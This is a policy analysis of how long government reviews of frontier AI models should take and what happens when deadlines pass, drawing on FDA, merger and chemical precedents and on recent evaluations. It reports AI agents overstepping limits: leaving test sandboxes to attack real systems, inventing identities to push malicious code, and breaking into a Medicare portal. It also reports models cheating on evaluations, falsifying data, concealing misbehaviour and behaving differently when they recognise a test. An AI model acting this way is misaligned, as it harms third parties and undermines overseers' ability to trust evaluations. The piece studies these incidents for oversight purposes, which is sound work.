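Each covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would assess the danger from the developer's models in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. It would cover models on sale and any substantially riskier ones used inside the company. Between reports, the developer would publish a system card, a document describing a model's test results and risks, whenever it put a materially more capable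 model on general release.

The company would also need a system card if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar or greater capability. This usefully adds to the usual rule about new versions, which depends only on whether the model has become more capable.

Starting six months after the law took effect, every covered developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, question its staff and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. The framework would not require the evaluator to finish before a model goes on sale. If a developer published a report in January and released a stronger model in March, the public would get the company's system card immediately but might not get the evaluator's full assessment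 until after the next report, in July.

Anthropic then sets out options for enforcement and doesn't commit itself to one. In the main version, an agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer hadn't completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do the job properly.
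- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to stop the agency from overreaching, such as requiring it to go to court first.

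Instead of a deadline, Anthropic's framework has the third violation, not allowing "sufficient time" for review. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer loses nothing if the reviewer runs out of time, while under Anthropic's, the developer may be punished for not allowing more. A company that handed over a model on Friday and released it on Monday would be taking an obvious risk. But the framework doesn't define "sufficient time", so a company that allowed three weeks couldn't know whether it had complied until the agency or a court decided. A fixed minimum review period, with a right to extend it when the developer is slow, would give developers more certainty and keep most of the protection.

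Anthropic has since turned these ideas into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a 72-hour deadline for evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The government could stop a model only through a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, one of the framework's four areas, isn't on that list.

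### Which bills in Congress have a review period?

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called Trump's order in June a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026). In September he announced the American AI Security Act, which would make the review compulsory. He introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

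Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency could extend the period only once, by another 30 days. A substantial modification to the model would restart the process.

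The NSA would have more power than CAISI would have under OpenAI's plan, because a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. The default rule is similar, though. If the government didn't finish its review on time, the developer could release the model, so the NSA could impose conditions only by meeting the deadline. It would have at most 60 days.

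Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has many cleared experts on computer security, but it is less obviously suited to judging whether a model gives useful advice about growing a virus. It would presumably need to borrow people from other agencies for that, which would use up some of the 30 days.

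The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence 54 days before the current Congress ends on 3 January. The bill would allow more time than that for a single extended review.

The better-known FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, takes a different approach. It grew out of their draft Great American AI Act, under which developers would publish safety frameworks and private organisations would audit them under Commerce Department oversight, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft required these audits twice a year. An audit on that schedule checks how a company manages its risks and can take place when no new release is planned.

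*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives) counts towards its threshold the computing power used in a model's original training run and in later fine-tuning or other substantial changes. A developer therefore couldn't stay below the threshold by building a powerful model in several smaller steps.

Other proposed deadlines apply to companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require operators of the largest systems to be able to shut them down and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack on Hugging Face that prompted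 the bill began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

Companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines do not require a public body to examine a model by a set date.

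Any review period in federal law will probably have to wait for the new Congress. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has released principles for AI legislation that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Trump would still have to sign any bill Congress passed, and his own order disclaims mandatory preclearance.

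## What happens when a review deadline passes?

If Congress sets a review period, some reviews will overrun it. AEI welcomes "shot clocks" for government permissions but leaves open what should happen when an agency misses one. The default rule could let the developer release the model anyway, make the developer wait, or give the agency more time. The choice affects how both sides behave from the first day of the review, because it determines who loses if the review is late.

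### What each default rule encourages

Under OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act, the developer may release the model if the government misses the review deadline. This protects companies from a slow or hostile agency and makes the agency run the most important tests first. But it gives the developer little reason to help. If the review period starts at the first notice, the company can hand over the most revealing version late, or submit its model while the testers are busy with a rival's. The agency has a reason to produce a quick, shallow report, since a thorough one that arrives late can't affect the release. An official can also avoid a difficult decision by letting the period run out.

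Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote in her June 2026 markup of OpenAI's blueprint that the required review "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, which could easily happen when several companies finish powerful models in the same month.

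Khan sees legitimate value in keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and its release. But she objects that CAISI couldn't block a release even if it finished its review on time, which would leave only publicity and liability as checks, and neither can undo a catastrophe. She suggests that Congress either fund CAISI to match its workload or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

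If release has to wait, a staff shortage has the opposite effect and makes the rule stricter than Congress intended. If Congress neglected the testing office, it would impose a moratorium without voting for one. Developers would want to submit complete information early, answer questions quickly and lobby for a bigger testing budget. But the agency would have little reason to hurry, because the public would blame its officials for a disaster caused by a model they had approved, while few people would notice the benefits lost to a delay. A developer could also keep using its model internally while it waited, unless the law covered internal use too.

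An extension only postpones the choice. If the agency can extend the period as often as it likes, it can in practice delay release indefinitely. If it can extend the period only once, it still needs a rule for the end of the second period. Officials may also come to treat the extension as routine, so that a 30-day review becomes a 60-day one. Congress could discourage this by making the agency name the unfinished test and explain what the result might change.

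### Why an office with spare time misses deadlines

A simple model from queueing theory illustrates how much capacity a deadline requires, although nobody has published the figures needed to forecast CAISI's workload. Suppose one team reviews AI models in the order they arrive. They arrive at random, averaging *a* per month. Review times also vary at random, and the team could finish an average of *m* reviews per month if it always had work. If *m* is greater than *a*, the long-run chance that a model's wait and review together take more than one month is *e*<sup>−(*m*−*a*)</sup>. For a two-month deadline, the exponent doubles.

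| Models arriving a month (*a*) | Reviews the team can finish a month (*m*) | Share of time the team is busy | Chance of exceeding one month | Chance of exceeding two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 37% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 75% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 5% | 0.2% |

One model a month is a modest workload. The roughly five frontier developers Khan counts would reach it if each submitted a model every five months. In the first row, the team has nothing to review half the time, yet it misses a one-month deadline for more than a third of the models, or four to five a year. If release is allowed by default, those models reach the public without a finished review.

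Some of the delay comes from slow reviews. If reviews take two weeks on average, 14 percent would take more than a month even without a queue. The rest of the delay comes from models arriving close together and having to wait. If arrivals rise by half, as they might if updates also needed reviews, the chance of missing the deadline rises from 37 to 61 percent.

Doubling the team's speed cuts the chance from 37 to 5 percent. Adding a second team working at the original speed cuts it only to about 15 percent, because that shortens the queue but not the individual reviews. Better tools, ready access to computing power and experienced testers could therefore matter more than the number of staff. One 30-day extension, as in the American AI Security Act, would cut the chance to 14 percent, about the same as adding the second team.

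The real figures could be better or worse. Review times probably vary less than the formula assumes, which would reduce the delays, and managers can move people to an urgent case. But companies often time their releases to compete, so models may arrive in tighter clusters than chance would produce. The formula also assumes that the team finishes every review properly, but a team under pressure can meet the deadline by testing less.

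The third row would be hard to defend in a budget hearing, because the team has no model to review three-quarters of the time. Fire crews also spend time waiting, and few people see that as a reason to close a fire station. Testers could use the spare time to examine models with published weights or develop new tests, as long as they could drop that work when a submission arrived.

### When is another month worth its cost?

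Suppose the deadline has arrived and the agency wants *d* more days. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a grave danger the testers haven't detected, and *q* the chance that the extra time would let them find it and get it fixed. *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *D* is the cost of delay per day. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *D* × *d*

If each day of delay costs $20 million, 30 more days cost $600 million. Suppose the danger would cause $1 trillion of damage, and the extra month has a one-in-four chance of finding and fixing it. Waiting is then worth the cost if *p*, the probability that the danger exists, is greater than 0.24 percent, or about 1 in 417.

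These inputs are also only illustrations. Nobody knows *p*, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from. Nobody knows *q* either. It depends on what tests can detect in the time available and on whether anybody can make the developer fix the problems found. The loss could be far more or less than $1 trillion, and some people will reject putting a price on mass death.

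The daily loss from delay is the easiest to estimate, but the developer has the best information about it and a reason to exaggerate. Its postponed revenue is a poor measure of what the public loses, because customers can usually keep using an older model or a competitor's. Still, the delay could hold back something valuable, such as a tool that finds software flaws before criminals do.

The threshold depends heavily on these guesses. If the extra month has only a 5 percent chance of finding and fixing the danger, the threshold rises from 0.24 to 1.2 percent. If the loss is $10 trillion and the other inputs keep their original values, it falls to 0.024 percent. Two reasonable officials could disagree about whether to wait on the same model, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

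The calculation is more useful for showing what the extra time must achieve. If the model spends the month in a queue, *q* is close to zero and waiting isn't worthwhile at any plausible level of danger. A rule that makes developers wait for an understaffed office may therefore cause all the harm of delay and provide hardly any protection. An agency that asks for an extension should have testers ready to start work.

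Each month in which testers find nothing also weakens the case for another extension. Suppose an official starts with *p* at 1 percent and keeps the other figures from the first example. After one such month, *p* falls to about 0.75 percent. She would grant five extensions and refuse the sixth, because *p* would then be just below the threshold. In practice she should probably stop sooner, because testers would run their most promising tests first, so *q* would fall too.

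### How drug reviewers responded to deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA agreed to review nine out of ten new drugs on time. The deadline was six months for urgent "priority" drugs and 12 months for standard drugs, which was cut to 10 months after 1997. If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still can't sell its drug. The deadlines put pressure on the FDA because it risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for its staff.

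The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines alone don't explain the drop, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two co-authors reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the result. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) then tested the idea on a longer run of data.

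They first looked at timing, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still awaiting a decision, adjusting for staff numbers and the drug's maker. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate for priority drugs was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before Congress introduced deadlines, the rate was lower in month six than in month four or month eight. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. That shift is hard to explain except as a response to the deadline.

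The safety analysis covered 337 drugs from 1993 onwards. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others, controlling for the disease, the year, the company's experience and whether the drug had priority. The odds that a drug would later need a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 3.27 times as high in the pre-deadline group. The odds that it would leave the market for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Few drugs leave the market, so the second figure is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 1.5 to 32.

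The comparison group included drugs that missed the deadline, which were probably among the most difficult to review. This counts against the explanation that difficult drugs both take longer to review and turn out to be more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials rushed the last stage of the review, when they consult outside advisers and settle the warnings on the label. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that this was happening. The FDA also consulted its advisory committees on a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines began, but there is only weak evidence that it consulted them least often just before a deadline.

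Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli give a serious reply from the FDA's side in *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 paper. They say that the paper's data contained several clear errors and that it left out obvious factors that could explain the results. After correcting the data and adding those factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also co-written the FDA's response to the 2008 paper, so they were defending their agency's record, but that doesn't make their corrections wrong.

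A later study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), supports a smaller effect. It followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and 32 percent of them had a safety event after approval. The rate was 1.9 times as high for treatments approved close to the deadline (95 percent confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.05). But treatments reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, perhaps because the FDA recognises straightforward cases and approves them quickly. This finding counts against the idea that short reviews are always careless. Overall, there is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but only suggestive and disputed evidence that they made the approvals less safe.

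Removing the legal deadline might not remove the rush. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.6 percent of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. No law requires regulators to finish by the end of the year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year, but only in the Asian countries. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were more novel or that companies had timed their applications to arrive then.

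They estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a faster review could do more good than harm, but relaxing the standard only in December would still make little sense. Their proposed remedies include spreading approvals more evenly over the year and creating a "holding tank", in which regulators re-examine some of the drugs from a busy period before giving final approval.

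### Mergers, where the clock waits for the companies

Under American merger law, the default favours the companies, but regulators can extend the deadline. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, they may complete the deal. An agency with concerns can issue a "second request" for documents and data, which extends the wait until, in most cases, 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. To stop the merger after that, the agency has to go to court.

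The agencies typically issue second requests for about 2 to 4 percent of reported deals. They use the first 30 days mainly to pick out the few deals that need a proper investigation, which often takes most of a year. A similar system for AI would use the first month to sort models and save the long reviews for those with worrying early results. It would also remove the advantage of giving testers access late, because a company that delayed its answers would delay its own release.

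When the merger agencies run out of time, they can also challenge a merger after the companies have completed it. In August 2021, during a surge in filings, the FTC began sending letters to companies whose deals it hadn't finished investigating, warning that the investigation remained open and that they would merge at their own risk. A missed deadline therefore gives companies only provisional permission, although breaking up a merged company is much harder than preventing the merger. An AI law could likewise keep a review open after release and require the developer to act on late findings.

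### Chemicals, where Congress reversed the default

Congress has tried both main default rules on new industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical, and the EPA has 90 days to review it, with a possible extension. Until 2016, the company could start production if the EPA took no action in that time. Congress then amended the law so that the EPA must decide on the chemical's risks before production can begin. If the EPA is late, it must refund the company's fee, but the company must still wait for the decision.

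The GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically finished less than 10 percent of these reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022. The change of default wasn't the only cause of the delays, because the 2016 law also required more work on each chemical, and the EPA didn't have enough staff to do it. But the episode shows what can happen when a legislature ends automatic permission without first giving the agency the capacity to do the reviews. The public gains a real check on new products, but companies with harmless products also have to wait. The refund evidently did little to reduce the delays. The FDA's fees gave it a much stronger reason to meet its deadlines, and some evidence suggests that its reviewers rushed as a result.

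### What carries over to AI?

The drug, merger and chemical cases show that the default rule and the agency's incentives are separate choices. The FDA may have rushed approvals even though its rule made companies wait. Congress could likewise make AI developers wait but still push testers into careless decisions by threatening their budget over each missed deadline. It would be safer to require the agency to publish the number of late reviews and, for each review it finished on time, the planned tests it skipped. Otherwise, the agency could look efficient by skipping tests to meet its deadlines.

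We can't infer from the drug studies how large the effects would be in AI testing. FDA reviewers have months to read the results of human trials that often took five to ten years, while AI testers have to produce much of their own evidence in weeks. With perhaps a dozen frontier models a year, researchers would also need decades to collect as many cases as the drug studies had, and they would struggle to tell whether models that testers approved in the final week before a deadline were more dangerous.

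The last stage of a drug review is settling the label, which means deciding what warnings and limits will make the drug safe enough to use. AI testers and developers have to do something similar when they agree on safeguards. If testers find on day 27 that a model helps with a dangerous virus, the remaining three days may be enough to write a warning but not to build and test a filter. A sensible timetable would set an earlier date for finishing the capability tests and reserve the rest of the time for fixes.

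The three fields also differ in how reversible mistakes are, which is the best guide to choosing a default for AI. If the model stays on the company's own servers, automatic permission is tolerable as long as the first release is limited, the review continues and late findings bind the developer. This would work much like the holding tank for drugs. If the company plans to publish the weights, which nobody can recall, the release should wait even after the deadline passes.

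Even the waiting rule needs a limit, or an agency could block a model for years by never finishing its review. One solution would be to allow a single extension for a named test. After that, the agency would have to ask a judge for more time and show what it had done with the first two months. The testing office would then need lawyers as well as engineers, and the judge would need to be able to assess the danger of an AI model in a few days.

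## Can a quick review find catastrophic dangers?

A judge in that position would depend on what the testers had found so far, and good testers can find a lot in a few days. Between 10 and 13 November 2026, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network and AISI's hardest test of hacking ability. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the model reached its target in all 12 attempts. OpenAI released the model in mid-November.

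But the test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A review can be quick if somebody has already built a good test for the danger. Testers have good tests for hacking, though models keep becoming too capable for them. The most informative tests for biological weapons are slow, and nobody has settled how to test for loss of control.

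### Which stages can a government speed up?

Testers have to get access to the model, set up the tests, draw out the model's full ability, run the tests, interpret the results and test again after the developer fixes any problems.

Outside evaluators' access depends on the developer. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less access to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days, and it had fast access to a version with a visible chain of thought on only two of them. A law could have required OpenAI to allow a fourth day, which Apollo couldn't have bought with a bigger budget.

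A law could also give testers the right to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before METR could publish it. METR says the staff didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information.

Testers can do most of the set-up before a model arrives. UK AISI built the Zero Energy test network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike UK AISI's earlier test networks, it had no planted way in. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.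 An office that started building such a test when the model arrived would miss even the 60-day limit in the American AI Security Act.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular, says the model averaged 59 percent on long, realistic hacking scenarios, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of shorter network-attack tasks, the score rose only from 94 to 100 percent because the older model was already close to the maximum. A testing office therefore has to keep building harder tests even when it has no model to review.

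Money and staff don't prevent mistakes in setting up a test. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes UK AISI admitting that a configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, though still no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they are partly inside a network than of whether they could get in.

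UK AISI made more serious mistakes in July. From the 25th to the 28th, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare an old test network with a new one. In 10 of the runs, AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) left the exercise and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

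UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But UK AISI hadn't specifically told the agents not to use the internet connection for an attack, and nobody was watching the runs live. A general security alert revealed the problem on 28 July, up to three days after it began, and the team stopped every run within an hour.

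UK AISI responded by tightening its network controls, adding live monitoring, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. It can reuse much of this work, but checking individual tasks still takes time, so safer evaluations may also be slower.

Money helps most in drawing out a model's full ability. Models often do better when testers let them work for longer, using more tokens, the fragments of text they read and write. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. The network had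 no active defenders, so the test couldn't show whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens for its shorter tasks so that it can compare models over several years, though it acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and also solved the sixth every time once the limit was removed. A reviewer short of computing power could easily conclude that the model can't reliably do the sixth task.

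Testers also have to give the model suitable tools and instructions, which takes skill as well as money. UK AISI describes even its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### How many runs are enough?

The test runs are easy to automate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median length, 12 runs would take almost eight days back to back, so UK AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days. But extra machines can't shorten a single run. If a task takes a model two weeks, one attempt would take up nearly half of a 30-day review.

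Testers need many runs to catch rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *r* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its September release show how much *r* can vary. To check whether the model would repeat the sort of attack they had seen in July, the testers simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which the internet appeared to be open but no real system could be reached. According to OpenAI, the model attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500.

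OpenAI looked for other misbehaviour by having the model redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as using a password without permission, in 34 tasks. The table uses these three rates.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (outside attacks, original instructions) | 72% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
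| 0.4% (outside attacks, clearer instructions) | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.06% (serious misbehaviour in coding tasks) | 0.6% | 6% | 27% |

Ten runs would probably reveal the most common of these problems and miss the other two. More computing power allows more runs, but the formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use.

UK AISI's full report on the simulated attacks gives a higher rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts it at 29.2 percent of runs for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The two accounts may cover different runs. The comparison between models is more useful than either figure alone because it shows the problem getting worse with each successive model in this test.

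### Reading the results and testing again

Interpreting the results is harder to speed up, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours) if METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, if it counted cheating as success.

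Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The test also had few hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

UK AISI has the same problem, and reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It has released free software that helps testers follow what an agent did, and another tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. These tools save time, but an expert still has to decide whether an unexpected solution is clever or dishonest. UK AISI published its first account of the July incident within a week, but didn't publish its analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did until 23 October, 87 days after the alert. That is longer than any review period Congress is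 now considering.

How long retesting takes depends on the fix. Rewording the instructions in the simulated attacks was quick and cut the rate from 12 percent to 0.4 percent. If the developer retrains the model, testers may have to repeat tests it has already passed, because training can change more than the developer intended. In May, about a month after the first results for Claude Mythos Preview, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version of the model. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved a second network that the earlier version had failed to solve.

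Better safeguards also take longer to test. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system UK AISI had tested by December 2025 could still be bypassed somehow. As safeguards improve, a review of fixed length will be less likely to find the remaining weaknesses.

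### What would more time still miss?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one of its highest reasoning settings and 51 percent at the highest. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the test and the testing period was so short.

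More realistic tests help. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 9.6 percent of them. In the tasks where neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that the improvement is real, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, it might not attack real systems. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models mistook reality for a simulation and attacked real systems, so UK AISI couldn't dismiss its results.

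There are no agreed measures for loss of control or for AI systems that improve themselves. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but METR's own measurement had failed, so it relied on OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR about cases where the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these problems. It would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks this is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", since testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems, and another month with the finished model might not be enough.

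Laboratory time limits how quickly reviewers can assess biological weapons risk. By December 2025, UK AISI had found that AI systems could beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and could help non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Testers can run the knowledge tests in hours, but measuring how much a new model helps non-experts requires another laboratory study with volunteers. More money can pay for more volunteers at once, but the cells they work with still take the same time to grow.

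A three-month study would outlast even an extended 60-day review, and the developer might release another model before the study ended. Governments could still run such studies continuously and use the results to interpret quicker tests. If an older model clearly helped beginners in the laboratory, officials should assume that a more capable one will too, unless its safeguards prevent that.

### What happened before any release review?

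The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was one of several incidents that began inside a test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed three organisations' systems during its own tests, because somebody had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says a second outside tester reported similar behaviour on 4 August, the day UK AISI disclosed its incident. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security groups that break-in with the testing incidents.

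A review before public release wouldn't have prevented the July incidents, because the models were running inside a developer's or a tester's own systems. Some of them already had public versions, but UK AISI had tested configurations that no customer could buy. Its incident also shows that testing can be dangerous. If a law required a government review of every frontier model, testers would switch off models' filters more often, so the testing office would need strong containment before it took on the extra work.

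Even when testing comes before release, the public may learn the results only afterwards. UK AISI describes its April test of Claude Mythos Preview as pre-deployment, but published the results after Anthropic announced the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a summary of the simulated attacks on release day, 3 September, and UK AISI published its full report 25 days later. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when UK AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests.

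The December results also covered GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed. OpenAI had already given the model its highest rating for hacking ability, but customers and network defenders had to wait 89 days after the model's release for this independent evidence.

### Access, reports and checks between releases

With continuous access, testers could run each new test on models already in use and each existing test on new versions. They could also start some of their work before a release review began, leaving less to do before the deadline. But developers would have to share unfinished models, including some they would never release, and protect every extra copy or account. Testers could limit this sharing by asking for access only when a model's capabilities had clearly increased. They could get deeper access by working inside the companies, as Fist and colleagues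 propose.

Incident reports help testers decide what to look for. UK AISI's simulated attacks grew out of recent incidents on real software projects, including its own in July. By early September it had built the test and found the same tendency in the next OpenAI model, before the public could use it. Without those incidents, the testers might not have thought to look for that tendency. A useful report would include the model's instructions, the safeguards in place, what the model did and how somebody noticed. It would cover near misses as well as successful attacks.

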